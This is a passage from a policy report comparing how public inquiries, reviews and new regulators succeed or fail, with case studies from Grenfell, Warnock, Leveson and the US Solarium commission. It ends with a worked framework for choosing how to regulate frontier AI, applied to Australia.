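
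Supporters of the American commission often attribute its success to its draft legislation and its allies in Congress. A narrow scope, good timing and members from more than one party are also plausible reasons.

| | US commission | California group | Senate committee | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting sponsor | Yes, the armed services committees | Yes, Wiener, and a governor who wanted an alternative | Lost, when the minister left | Yes, the prime minister |
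| Draft law | Yes, in the report | No, but a bill was already moving | No | No |
| Narrow scope | Partly, limited to national security | Yes | No | No |
| Timing | Before two annual defence bills | Three months before the session ended | Five months before an election | Two months after the breach became public |
| Cross-party membership | Yes, through the appointments | Not by design | Yes, but split on the main proposal | Yes, with a long dissent |
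| Result by December 2026 | Many proposals enacted, some since weakened | Much of the report enacted | Central proposal refused | Regulator announced, no law yet |

The results best match whether a review had a sponsor waiting for it. At least part of the main advice was adopted from each of the three reviews that did, but none was adopted from the one that lost its sponsor. Good timing matches the results almost as well, though timing is too easily judged good after a proposal has succeeded. Wiener's bill served much the same purpose as a draft law, because it gave officials and legislators something to start from.

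Cross-party membership seems to matter less than many designers of inquiries would expect. California succeeded without it, helped by a large Democratic majority in the legislature. The Senate committee had members from across politics, but its main proposal still failed. Agreement on a specific recommendation probably matters more than balanced membership. The joint committee got an early result despite its broad scope, but that result came from an incident and covered only the part of the committee's subject that the incident had exposed.

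Four cases are too few to settle which of the five features made a difference. Suppose none of them did, and a coin toss decided whether each review had each feature. A given feature would match the four results perfectly one time in 16, and the chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − (15/16)^5, or about 28%. The real chance of a false pattern is higher, because several entries in the table are judgement calls by someone who already knew the results.

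The features also occur together. A sponsor in the legislature can arrange for draft text, choose a convenient date and keep the subject manageable, so comparing these cases can't separate the sponsor's effect from those of the other three features. Tama compared 51 commissions and still struggled with problems like this. The joint committee's result is also provisional, since the regulator bill could stall or lose its strongest provisions, as Senate Bill 53 lost its audits.

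Company support is not in the table, but it could explain as much as any of the five features that are. The measures that succeeded had support from at least some of the companies they affected. Technology companies had seats on the American commission and stood to gain from many of its proposals. Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53 before the legislature passed it, and OpenAI told the Australian committee that it would support mandatory incident reporting. None of the four reviews led a government to impose a rule that every leading developer opposed.

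## Keeping recommendations in force after the inquiry closes and the government changes

After a government accepts a recommendation, its departments may never carry it out, and if they do, a later government can undo the work. Regular checks by someone outside the department make inaction less likely but can do little to prevent a later reversal. Nearly all the reforms that have outlasted their governments were written into law and had organised supporters when new ministers arrived, though some reforms with both still failed.

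### Who checks once the inquiry has closed

Brian Langstaff kept the Infected Blood Inquiry open to watch what ministers did with his final report, but few chairs have terms of reference that allow this. In June 2026 a committee of MPs asked Philip Norton, the Conservative peer who had chaired the Lords committee on inquiries, what other chairs can do if the government responds badly. He said they have no formal options, according to the transcript in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry (Stage 1)* (2026). They can speak only as individuals, and a judge who has returned to the bench may be wary of doing so.

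Earlier in the year, two former panel members of the inquiry into child sexual abuse told the home secretary in a letter that the government had weakened a proposed duty to report abuse until it was ineffective. In their view, ministers had quietly rejected the recommendation while claiming to have implemented it in full.

Someone else usually has to do the checking, and there are five main ways to arrange it.

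| Method | Who judges progress | What it can demand | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The government | A written reply | The reply itself |
| Parliamentary committee | MPs or peers | Answers from ministers, in public | Other work, or an election that replaces its members |
| Government dashboard | The government | Nothing | Ministers who stop updating it |
| Statutory monitor | An independent official | Whatever its founding law allows | A new law, or a budget cut |
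| Private tracking | Former members or victims' families | Nothing | Lack of money or energy |

#### A duty to respond

The *Inquiries Act 2005* requires that a statutory inquiry's report be published and that the minister lay it before Parliament, but it does not require the government to respond. Responses are a matter of convention, as Ireton points out. Norton was mistaken in saying, in a Lords debate in April 2025, that the government is legally obliged to respond.

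American law requires the transportation secretary to answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The Federal Railroad Administration, which is part of that department, has still acted on very few of them. A duty to respond puts the government's position in writing, which helps anyone who later wants to hold ministers to it. The duty would be more useful if the reply also had to name a completion date and a responsible official.

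#### A parliamentary committee

In 2024 the Lords committee proposed a permanent committee of MPs and peers to follow up every public inquiry. The new committee would publish all the reports and government responses in one place, question ministers, grade progress on each recommendation and look for failures that several inquiries had found. The UK Government replied that this was a matter for Parliament.

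The new committee still doesn't exist. In July 2025 the Lords committee that decides whether to set up new committees said this one would be difficult to fund. Simon Hoare, who chairs the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, expects his committee to take on the job. It is still working out how to do this and should have a plan in early 2027.

Norton would prefer a dedicated committee, because one with other responsibilities can lose track of old recommendations and the public wouldn't know whom to approach. Hoare suggested that renaming the committee he already has might be cheaper. Hoare is probably right that the name matters less than the work, but the work needs staff. Committees already had the power to follow up inquiries, but they gave dedicated oversight to only 6 of 68.

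Earlier recommendations about inquiries show what happens when nobody checks whether the government has acted. In 2014 a Lords committee made 33 such recommendations, and the government accepted 19. Ten years later, Norton's committee could not find one that the government had implemented. Ministers had promised to legislate when parliamentary time allowed, but no legislation followed.

#### Government dashboards

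The UK government began publishing its progress on inquiry recommendations online in July 2025 with the Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025). The Cabinet Office added a dashboard for the Covid inquiry that November. It added another for the Post Office inquiry in March 2026 and, that October, one for the Cranston Inquiry, which examined the deaths of people crossing the Channel in a small boat.

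Users of the Grenfell dashboard can search by recommendation, by the organisation responsible and by whether the government accepted the recommendation in full or in principle. This is an improvement on the situation facing the Thirlwall Inquiry's lawyers, who had to search for scattered public evidence of what had happened to earlier recommendations and often found none.

But the government still judges its own progress. Each inquiry has a separate dashboard, which makes it harder to notice when two inquiries have made the same recommendation to the same department. The government has been slower to publish its promised guidance on running inquiries. It accepted the need for this in February 2025, and 13 months later a minister said in a written answer that the handbook would appear "in due course".

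#### A statutory monitor

Australia's royal commission into aged care, which reported in early 2021, recommended an independent official to oversee the system, and Parliament created the post of Inspector-General of Aged Care in 2023. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Reporting*, the office must by law produce two progress reports and two reviews of how the government has implemented the royal commission's recommendations. When the office investigates a wider problem, the head of the government body concerned must formally respond to its recommendations.

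The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Progress Report* (2025) assessed all 148 of the royal commission's recommendations as of 1 January 2025, nearly four years after the commission and after a change of government in 2022. The government had finished only 31 (21%), made substantial progress on 54 and partial progress on 53, and had not started 10.

Natalie Siegel-Brown, the Inspector-General, thought this count missed the main problem. A new Aged Care Act put about 60 of the recommendations into effect, but many of them were not the ones that would change the system most. For example, the royal commission had wanted people to be entitled to care, but the government chose to keep rationing it. On a dashboard, that refusal would count the same as a refusal to change a form. An independent monitor with knowledge of the subject can say which refusals matter most.

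Ireton's Australian examples, in which governments implemented every recommendation they had accepted after a monitor started checking, look much better than this. The aged care reforms were unusually expensive, and the Inspector-General's total includes recommendations the government had rejected, but a monitor still doesn't guarantee a high rate. Norton thinks that knowing someone will check has a deterrent effect on ministers. He told MPs that one Australian government had claimed to have implemented a recommendation until monitors found that nothing had happened.

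The minister received the 2025 progress report by 1 June, but it was not published until September, eight months after the date of the progress it described. That delay is tolerable for nursing homes but too long for frontier AI, where a monitor should publish its findings directly, at least twice a year.

#### Former members and bereaved families

The ten members of the 9/11 Commission raised private money to continue as a pressure group after the commission closed. In December 2005 they graded the government on 41 of their proposals, giving five Fs, twelve Ds and only one A, an A-minus. The grades got wide press coverage. The Democrats campaigned on carrying out the remaining proposals, which the former commissioners had listed for them. In 2007, after the Democrats had won control of Congress, it passed a second law to carry out many of those proposals.

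Bereaved families can be even more persistent. On 28 September 2026, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK started its own tracker for the Covid inquiry. Its *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* lists 11 of the first 36 recommendations as on track, 13 as making moderate progress, 6 as making little progress and 6 as rejected by the government. These ratings are not especially harsh, because a recommendation can be on track without being complete. The group has no right to see government documents, but anyone can now compare its ratings with the official ones and ask ministers about the differences.

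Families can also revive a recommendation after a government has refused it. In December 2023 the Conservative government ruled out a legal duty of candour for public officials, which the families of the 97 people killed in the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster had long wanted. MPs approved the duty unanimously in July 2026, 37 years after the disaster, and it will cover the intelligence services too (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

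An inquiry into frontier AI that begins before a disaster will have no bereaved families to campaign for its recommendations. Its former members are the most likely to do so instead, if they are willing and can find the money.

### Grenfell, two years after the final report

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, made 58 recommendations. The government accepted 49 in full and nine in principle, according to a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe, *The Government’s Annual Report 2026 on its response*. The UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) also covers three recommendations left over from the inquiry's first report, for a total of 61.

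| Subject | Recommendations | Complete | In progress | Share complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction industry | 28 | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| Fire and rescue services | 13 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Response and recovery | 14 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Vulnerable people, and the first report | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Total | 61 | 30 | 31 | 49% |

This is faster than most British inquiries seem to manage. The government had completed 12 recommendations by February 2026, 21 by the time of the UK Government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) and 30 by September. At that pace it would finish in the second half of 2027, but it expects to take until the end of 2029 because some of the remaining recommendations need new laws. The next general election will be held before then, so a different government may have to complete the work.

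The easier recommendations have tended to be completed first. One asked the police to make clear, when describing their "casualty bureau", that it doesn't give the public information about people caught up in an emergency. The UK Government acknowledges that a review of the Manchester Arena bombing made a similar recommendation in 2018. The government also counts two recommendations on emergency response as complete because ministers have decided when to intervene and have set out a programme for updating guidance. That may be all the inquiry asked for, but the public would probably expect "complete" to mean that local emergency services now do something differently.

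The inquiry's first recommendation, a single regulator for the construction industry, is still in progress. The UK Government accepted it in principle, but the new regulator won't test and certify building products or issue certificates of compliance. Ministers think those roles would give it a conflict of interest. Their objection is reasonable, but it means the regulator will differ slightly from the one the inquiry proposed, even when the dashboard eventually lists the recommendation as complete.

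None of these figures measures whether people live in safer buildings. By the end of July 2026, builders had finished removing dangerous cladding from 1,833 of the 4,697 residential buildings the government was monitoring. The government thinks those 4,697 are only 64–81% of the buildings its programmes will eventually cover, so work is complete on roughly a quarter to a third of the likely total. An AI dashboard should likewise report both which recommendations officials have closed and what companies are doing, such as how many frontier models had independent tests before release.

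### Three reforms that faced the same new government

A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats replaced the UK's Labour government in May 2010 and started looking for spending and regulations to cut. It inherited reforms from three earlier inquiries. It went ahead with one, cut back another, and tried to abolish the institution at the centre of the third before giving up. Comparing these three is more informative than comparing reforms from different countries, because the ministers and the budget pressure were the same.

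#### The Warnock committee

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the Conservative government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the technology. The committee reported in July 1984. Its main proposals were a statutory authority to license clinics and researchers, and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

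Three members of the Warnock committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban all embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Research funders and doctors then set up a voluntary licensing body, while scientists and patients campaigned for the Warnock approach. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority later that year, and Labour governments kept it.

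In 2010 the coalition proposed to abolish the authority and divide its work among other bodies, including the Care Quality Commission. Most people who replied to the consultation objected, and ministers dropped the plan in January 2013.

#### The Pensions Commission

The Labour government appointed the Pensions Commission in December 2002 because too few people were saving for retirement. It had three members: Adair Turner, who had led the main employers' organisation; Jeannie Drake, a trade union official; and the academic John Hills. Their first report, in 2004, set out the problem without recommending a solution. They proposed one in November 2005, after the parties, employers and unions had had a year to argue about the facts.

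The commission recommended that employers enrol workers in a pension automatically but let them opt out. Parliament passed the main law in 2008, with a start date of 2012, so employers had enrolled no one under it when the coalition took office. The coalition ordered a quick review, which proposed some changes but advised going ahead. The largest employers started enrolling staff in October 2012. Minimum contributions rose in steps until 2019, by which time employers had enrolled about 10 million people. In 2025 another Labour government revived the commission, with Drake as chair, to examine whether people were saving enough.

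#### The Soham vetting scheme

Michael Bichard's inquiry into the Soham murders is the standard example of a quick inquiry that worked, and Norris cites it as one in *The Hillsborough Law should be a starting point for reform*, but the inquiry's most ambitious proposal did not last.

Bichard recommended a register of people cleared to work with children or vulnerable adults. Parliament passed a law to create it in 2006, and the government set up a new authority to decide whom to bar. By 2009 ministers planned to make about 11 million people register. Several well-known children's authors said they would stop visiting schools, and the government reduced the number to about 9 million. The coalition's home secretary, Theresa May, halted registration in June 2010, about six weeks before it was due to open. A 2012 law abolished the register and merged the authority with the office that checked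 criminal records.

Criminal-record checks and the lists of barred people remain, so the inquiry still had a large and lasting effect. The coalition removed the part that would have applied to millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

In May 2010, the vetting scheme and automatic enrolment were both in law and would affect millions of people, but neither had yet reached the public. The Conservatives had supported automatic enrolment in opposition, and employers and unions had helped to design it. Few organised groups were as keen to defend the vetting scheme, and many voters thought it treated them as suspects.

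### Reforms that came late or fell apart

#### Canada's commission on reproductive technologies

Canada examined almost the same subject as Warnock, with much less success. Its Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies started in 1989 and reported in November 1993, with 293 recommendations. The Progressive Conservative government that had appointed it had lost an election three weeks earlier. The commission had also split publicly, and the government had dismissed four of its members after they sued over how the chair was running it.

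The new Liberal government introduced a bill in 1996, but it died when the prime minister called an election the following year. Parliament passed the *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* in March 2004, more than ten years after the report. A federal agency to license clinics opened in 2006. Quebec argued that regulating medical treatment was a matter for the provinces, and in December 2010 the Supreme Court struck down much of the law. The agency had little left to do, and the federal government announced its closure in the 2012 budget.

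The Act's criminal bans survived, including those on human cloning and paying surrogate mothers. They needed no licensing agency and were within the federal government's powers. A court can undo a reform even if every party in parliament supports it, so a federal AI inquiry in Canada or Australia should get legal advice on the limits of federal power before it designs a regulator.

#### New Zealand's commission on genetic modification

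New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification reported in July 2001, after 14 months. It advised the country to keep its options open and proceed carefully. Parliament changed the law in 2003 to let regulators approve the release of a modified organism with conditions. The Labour-led government also created the Bioethics Council the commission had recommended, to advise on the ethical and cultural questions and consult the public.

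The council was an advisory committee that had not been set up by an Act of Parliament, so the National-led government that took office in November 2008 was able to abolish it the following March without a vote in Parliament.

The regulations lasted much longer. No government introduced a bill to replace them until December 2024, more than a decade after scientists began using modern gene-editing methods. The rules on releasing modified organisms had proved so strict in practice that farmers weren't growing any modified crops commercially, even though the commission had wanted to keep options open. Durability is therefore not always a success, and a frontier AI rule that nobody had revised for 20 years would almost certainly be a bad one.

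#### The Leveson inquiry

The UK government set up the Leveson inquiry in 2011 after journalists at the *News of the World* hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl. The first part, on the culture and ethics of the press, reported in November 2012. The second part was to investigate who had broken the law at newspaper companies and how the police had handled the lawbreaking, but it had to wait until the criminal trials were over.

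In March 2018, after the trials, the government cancelled the second part of the inquiry before it had started. David Cameron, who had promised the inquiry as prime minister, had left office by then, and the Conservatives had pledged in their 2017 manifesto to drop the second part. Matt Hancock, the culture secretary, argued that the press had changed and that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Brian Leveson, the inquiry's chair, strongly disagreed. MPs voted against reviving the second part by 304 to 295.

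Leveson's main recommendation in the first part was that newspapers join an independent regulator approved by an official body, but the largest newspapers never did. To encourage them to join, Parliament passed a rule in 2013 that would generally have made a newspaper outside such a regulator pay both sides' costs in a legal case, even if it won. The rule could take effect only when a minister signed an order. No minister did, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

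An AI inquiry that reports in two phases runs the same risk. If the commissioners leave their account of past incidents until last, ministers may decide they no longer need it. A gap of six months between the phases is much safer than one of more than five years.

#### South Australia's nuclear waste proposal

A proposal can fail without a change of government. In 2015 South Australia's Labor premier, Jay Weatherill, appointed a royal commission on the nuclear industry, chaired by the former state governor Kevin Scarce. The commission reported in May 2016 that the state could earn more than A$100 billion, after costs, by storing other countries' used nuclear fuel. It also warned that this would require broad public consent.

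Weatherill's government tested that by asking a jury of more than 300 randomly selected citizens. In November about two thirds of them said the state shouldn't pursue the idea under any circumstances, and many didn't trust the figures. The opposition Liberals withdrew their support within days. Weatherill suggested a referendum, but in June 2017 he said the plan was dead.

The proposal would have needed support from governments of both parties for decades, and customers abroad would have wanted some assurance of that support. Once the Liberals withdrew, there was little point in passing a law they could later repeal. South Australia's AI commission has a better chance of avoiding this problem, because most of its subjects don't depend on a single large, permanent decision.

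### The US cyber commission's yearly scores

Of the cases here, only the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission had yearly assessments that continued through a change of president. Congress created it in 2018 to work out how to defend the country against serious cyberattacks. Four of its members were serving in Congress (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent allied with the Democrats), and its main report in March 2020 made 82 recommendations. The official commission closed at the end of 2021. Its leaders then continued as a private project, CSC 2.0, at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and kept publishing assessments.

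| Status of the 82 original recommendations | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 48% | 35% |
| Nearly implemented | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 12% | 17% |
| Limited progress or serious obstacles | 8% | 14% |

In 2024 this was one of the best records of any inquiry in the field. A year later about ten fewer recommendations were fully implemented, a drop of roughly a quarter. CSC 2.0 mainly blamed cuts to staff and budgets under the new Trump administration, including at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which lost about a third of its workforce. The State Department also split up the cyber bureau that the commission had proposed, although Congress had written it into law.

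The scorers had written the recommendations and wanted the government to spend more on them, so others might have judged the cuts less severely. But they had given the government rising scores in earlier years, using the same list, and the fall is too large to dismiss as a change of mood.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, probably the commission's best-known proposal, still exists. Congress created it by law in January 2021, and the new administration filled the post. Counting surviving institutions would have missed most of the decline. Few official dashboards would show it either, because officials tend to stop looking at a recommendation once they have marked it complete. A monitor should recheck completed recommendations and be willing to downgrade them.

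### What protects a reform, and when it doesn't

#### Statute

A government can easily close a body it created by executive decision, as New Zealand's did with the Bioethics Council. Repealing a law is harder because it takes time and votes, and gives opponents a chance to organise. Parliament enacted Leveson's rule on legal costs, but the rule never took effect because ministers were allowed to choose when it would start. A law on frontier AI should therefore set its own start dates, so that ministers need Parliament's approval to delay it.

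#### An institution with its own budget

Independent income seems to help a regulator or scheme survive only if the people paying can accept the cost or pass it on. Britain's fertility regulator gets most of its income from fees on the clinics it licenses, so closing it would have saved the government little. The Canadian agency depended on public money and closed in a year of cuts. The Soham register would have paid for itself through a £64 fee from everyone who registered except volunteers, but the fee made it more unpopular.

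Frontier AI developers could easily afford to fund a regulator, but there are so few of them that one company's departure could leave the regulator short of money. The regulator might also become reluctant to upset its largest funders. A levy that Parliament sets for several years at a time would be safer than a fee for each test.

#### People who would lose by repeal

Automatic enrolment survived the change of government in 2010 because it was protected by an agreement between organisations that expected to live with the result. No workers were receiving employers' contributions under the reform yet, whereas abolishing it now would take those contributions away from millions. Beneficiaries probably matter more in later years, once a reform has had time to create them.

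#### Sunk investment

The coalition halted the vetting register even though the previous government had spent money on staff and computer systems for it. Ministers can write off public money, especially if their opponents spent it. Investment protects a policy better when it comes from someone outside government who will complain if the policy is dropped, such as a company that has built a chip factory or an employer that has changed its payroll.

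#### Cross-party membership

Having members from several parties seems to help more with passing a law than with protecting it afterwards. The Solarium commission's membership helped it get proposals through Congress, but many of the losses in 2025 came from decisions inside the administration, where its allies in Congress had less control. The Warnock committee's main proposals have lasted for decades, even though it had no formal balance between parties and couldn't agree on its most contentious subject. Agreement between party leaders can also break down. All three main parties backed the new system of press regulation in 2013, but by 2017 the Conservatives had promised to repeal the rule on legal costs.

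#### Who would defend a rule on frontier AI

Rules for frontier AI will probably resemble press regulation more than pensions. A few rich and well-connected companies would pay for them and could campaign for repeal. The public would benefit, but nobody could identify the attacks that safety tests had prevented.

An inquiry can partly make up for this by giving other organisations a reason to want its recommendations kept. If developers must send their test results to hospitals, banks and power companies that use their models, those customers will notice when the results stop. Insurers and independent testing firms would also come to depend on the results. Developers that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep the rules so that new competitors must follow them too. These groups are weaker defenders than 10 million pension savers, but Leveson's reforms had little such support from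 business.

A government can't bind its successor through an inquiry's terms of reference. It can promise to set up the monitor in the first bill that follows the report, while it still has the votes. For a national inquiry into frontier AI, a clause on follow-up could read:

13. After the report: The Government will reply to every recommendation within three months. It will give reasons for each refusal, and a completion date and responsible official for each acceptance. The Commission will publish draft legislation, including start dates, for any recommendation that needs a new law. The Government will ask Parliament to give an independent monitor a five-year budget and access to the relevant documents. The monitor will publish an assessment directly every six months and will report any completed recommendation that the Government has since weakened. Former commissioners may give evidence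 to Parliament about implementation.

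## Choosing between a review, a regulator and a sequence of both

A government with no frontier AI regulator should introduce a bill to create one if it has at least an even chance of passing it. If the odds are much worse, it should start with a short review, preferably while an existing body uses a few temporary powers. Where a regulator already has the right powers, a general inquiry delays action and adds little.

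A government can work out which of these situations it is in by asking five questions. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

### Five questions to ask in order

#### Does a body with the necessary powers already exist?

If an existing body already has the necessary powers, it should use them, because an inquiry would only add a stage at which a minister could say no. For frontier AI, a body needs at least the right to see and test a model, the right to hear about incidents, and some way to make a company fix a serious problem. Most existing AI bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, lack these powers.

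Government lawyers should also look for powers in less obvious places, as the US Commerce Department did with export controls. This takes weeks and should be done before commissioners are appointed, because it may show that a minister can already act. If a regulator has the powers but isn't using them, the government needs a quick review of that regulator, like the one Penny Dash carried out in England, rather than a general inquiry into AI.

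#### Do officials understand the harm well enough to write rules?

The choice usually depends on the kind of rule needed. The Australian review that followed the Medicare breach acknowledged that nobody, including the companies building advanced AI, yet knows the full extent of its risks. PM&C still argued for regulation with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". OpenAI reported the breach by writing to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times. Officials can write a rule about whom a company must tell, and how quickly, without predicting what future models will do.

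A rule on when a company must stop using a model is much harder to write, because it needs a reliable test of whether the model is dangerous. If officials can't draft even one useful rule with confidence, the review should come first.

#### Is there a majority for legislation now?

Ministers should count votes for particular powers, because support for "AI safety" in general tends to shrink once a bill specifies who has to pay for an audit. If those powers have enough votes and officials can write the rules, the government should legislate. It shouldn't assume it will still have the votes in a year, since much of the support may be a reaction to a recent incident that people will forget.

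If there aren't enough votes to create a regulator, a review might help to win them, as the California working group seems to have done for a governor who had vetoed an earlier bill.

#### Would the report arrive before the decisions it should inform?

If a government takes two months to appoint a chair, the review takes nine, and ministers take three to reply, the reply comes 14 months after the announcement. Such a review is a poor way to inform a bill that ministers want to introduce within a year, unless it publishes an interim report on the bill's contents. It could still inform later decisions, such as where to set a threshold that officials can change without a new law.

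#### Who will still be there to press for action?

The government should be able to name a person or organisation that will act on the findings. If it can name only the current minister, a review is especially risky, because the minister may have left by the time the review reports. A new regulator would also be vulnerable to the minister's departure, but it would at least have staff, a budget and a legal duty to carry on.

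#### The questions applied to Australia

| Question | Australia in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing body with the powers? | No. The AI Safety Institute can test models but can't give orders |
| Harm understood well enough? | Yes for incident reporting and access to models, but not yet for deciding when to halt one |
| Majority now? | Probably, for reporting and independent testing. The government has promised both, and a committee led jointly by the two main parties supports a regulator |
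| Would a new report arrive in time? | Probably not. A nine-month review announced in January 2027 would report around December, and the government plans to legislate during 2027 |
| Who would press for action? | The prime minister for now, with an election likely by mid-2028 |

Australia should therefore legislate first on reporting and testing, without starting another general review. It may well need a narrower review later, on which safety test results should stop a company from releasing a model.

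### Why the comparison is uneven

Studies of regulators cover only those that exist, so a country that would have to create one can't simply apply their success rates when choosing between a regulator and an inquiry.

Suppose an established regulator acts on 80% of the serious problems it finds. In a country without one, suppose there is a 40% chance that parliament passes a law to create one, a 60% chance that the law contains suitable powers, and a 70% chance that the regulator gets enough money and staff. The chance that it acts on a given serious problem is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 13%. These figures are invented, but the chance of action must be discounted in a similar way wherever the regulator has yet to be created.

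Australia's planned AI regulator is one such promise. Ten days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the government had set neither penalty amounts nor a timetable for legislation, and planned more consultation before drafting. Staffing is also uncertain. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set capability requirements for the people who will test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

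This discount also applies to an inquiry. Its most useful recommendation may be to create a regulator, as the Warnock committee's was, and that regulator would still need a law, powers, money and staff. Ministers would also have to accept the recommendation, so the inquiry adds a step. It is worth adding only if the report improves the odds at the later steps enough to make up for the extra one, by persuading doubtful legislators or improving the law.

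This also means the two institutions aren't always alternatives. If an inquiry leads to a regulator that operates for 30 years, someone comparing their records could credit the regulator with everything that followed and the inquiry with only a single recommendation.

### A worked comparison of three designs

Take an imaginary country that has no frontier AI law and a testing institute without legal powers. Success means that, four years from now, a regulator with suitable powers is open and properly staffed. The government can choose from three designs:

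- A nine-month review alone, with a bill afterwards if ministers accept its advice.
- A bill to create a regulator immediately.
- A nine-month review with interim powers, followed by a bill. Parliament quickly passes a short law that lets the institute test models, receive incident reports and order a temporary halt. These powers expire after two years.

Each cell below contains a central guess, with a plausible range in brackets. Nobody has good data for these steps, and readers can replace any figure they disagree with.

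| Step | Review alone | Regulator bill now | Review with interim powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review reports in time | 90% (80–95%) | Not needed | 90% (80–95%) |
| Ministers accept its proposal for a regulator | 60% (40–80%) | Not needed | 60% (40–80%) |
| Parliament passes the regulator bill | 60% (40–80%) | 40% (15–70%) | 69% (44–88%) |
| The law contains suitable powers | 80% (70–90%) | 60% (40–80%) | 80% (70–90%) |
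| The regulator gets money and staff | 70% (50–90%) | 70% (50–90%) | 70% (50–90%) |
| Chance of success | 18% (4–49%) | 17% (3–50%) | 21% (5–54%) |

The 69% chance of passing the full bill assumes a 60% chance that parliament passes the interim powers. If it does, their expiry date forces another vote, and the chance of passing the full bill rises to 75%. If it doesn't, the review continues and that chance stays at 60%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 60%, or 69%.

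Each range in the bottom row runs from the product of all the low figures to the product of all the high ones, so the extremes are unlikely. The ranges overlap almost completely. The review with interim powers leads by four percentage points, but that is a reason to choose it only if the assumptions behind the lead fit the country.

#### What changes the ranking

The comparison depends most on the chance that a regulator bill would pass now. Raising that chance from 15% to 70% raises the immediate bill's chance of success from about 6% to 29%. With everything else unchanged, the immediate bill becomes more likely to succeed than the review with interim powers once its chance of passing reaches about 50%.

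The immediate bill would also rank first if the chance of ministers accepting the review's proposal fell below about 48%, which could easily happen if the minister who appointed the review leaves. It would also rank first if officials had better than a 75% chance of choosing suitable powers without a review, because the country would then gain too little from waiting. Money and staff make a big difference to the chance of success, but they don't affect the ranking as long as all three designs are equally likely to get them.

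The table also leaves out any chance of success after a bill is defeated, which is too pessimistic. California got its law a year after the governor vetoed an earlier bill. Suppose a government whose bill fails can still appoint a review, with half the usual chance of success, or about 9%. The immediate bill's total chance of success then rises to 22%, slightly higher than that of the review with interim powers, and the bill needs only about a 36% chance of passing to match the review. A government whose bill has between a 36% and 50% chance of passing therefore has to judge whether a defeat would prompt useful debate or put legislators off the subject for years.

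The case for interim powers is stronger than the bottom row suggests, because the table leaves out anything they do before the regulator opens. If they start after six months and last two years, a 60% chance of passing them provides about 14 months of cover on average. An immediate bill might take a year to pass, and the regulator another year to open. By the time the interim powers expired, that regulator would have provided only about one month of cover on average (six months multiplied by 17%). The interim powers are narrower, so the months aren't equivalent, but the gap is large.

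Interim powers also carry a risk that is hard to quantify. Legislators who have passed a small law may feel they have dealt with the problem, which would lower the 75%. If it fell below 60%, the interim powers would make a permanent regulator less likely.

### The argument that a review postpones regulation

Critics of reviews often suspect that ministers appoint them to avoid acting. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

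1. Ministers won't introduce rules on a subject while a review is examining it.
2. They would have introduced rules if they had not appointed the review.
3. The risk grows while everyone waits.
4. When the report arrives, ministers can ignore it or order more consultation.

If all four are true, appointing a review makes timely rules less likely, whatever the commissioners recommend.

The easiest premise to accept is that the risk is growing, because models have improved quickly at cyber tasks. Ministers can also ignore a report. The Australian Senate committee, for example, waited 16 months for a reply that rejected its main proposal.

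It is much less certain that ministers would have acted without a review. The UK government still hasn't introduced the frontier AI legislation it promised in 2024 to seek, although it had no independent inquiry to wait for. A government that doesn't want to regulate can usually find another reason to delay. In that case a review adds little delay and might embarrass ministers into acting. The objection that a review causes delay is strongest when a bill is ready and has the votes, which is also when a review has least to offer.

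A government can legislate while a review is running, so a review doesn't have to delay regulation. South Australia's government promised that its royal commission would not hold up state AI rules, and repeated the promise in October, according to Information Age. The promise was right, but it is easy to keep if the state is preparing few rules. The government could make it more useful by publishing a list of the AI measures it is preparing, with a date for each. If ministers then missed a date and blamed the commission, voters would know that they had broken the promise.

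The federal government gives better evidence for the reply, because Albanese announced a regulator while the joint parliamentary committee was still writing its report. But he also plans more consultation, which shows that a government can delay after it has decided to act, even when no inquiry is under way.

One drawback of legislating during a review is that parliament may enact something the commissioners were about to recommend against. The government can limit this risk by deciding at the start which measures should wait for the report. Duties to report incidents and allow testing can go ahead, because the commissioners will need the information anyway, while licensing, bans and the threshold for halting a model can wait.

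### The argument that early rules fix mistakes in place

Other critics worry that governments will regulate too soon. They argue that legislators don't yet understand the technology, and that bad rules will be hard to remove because companies and officials will organise their work around whatever rules come first. David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change a technology's course early on, before it knows what harm the technology will do, but change has become difficult by the time the harm is obvious.

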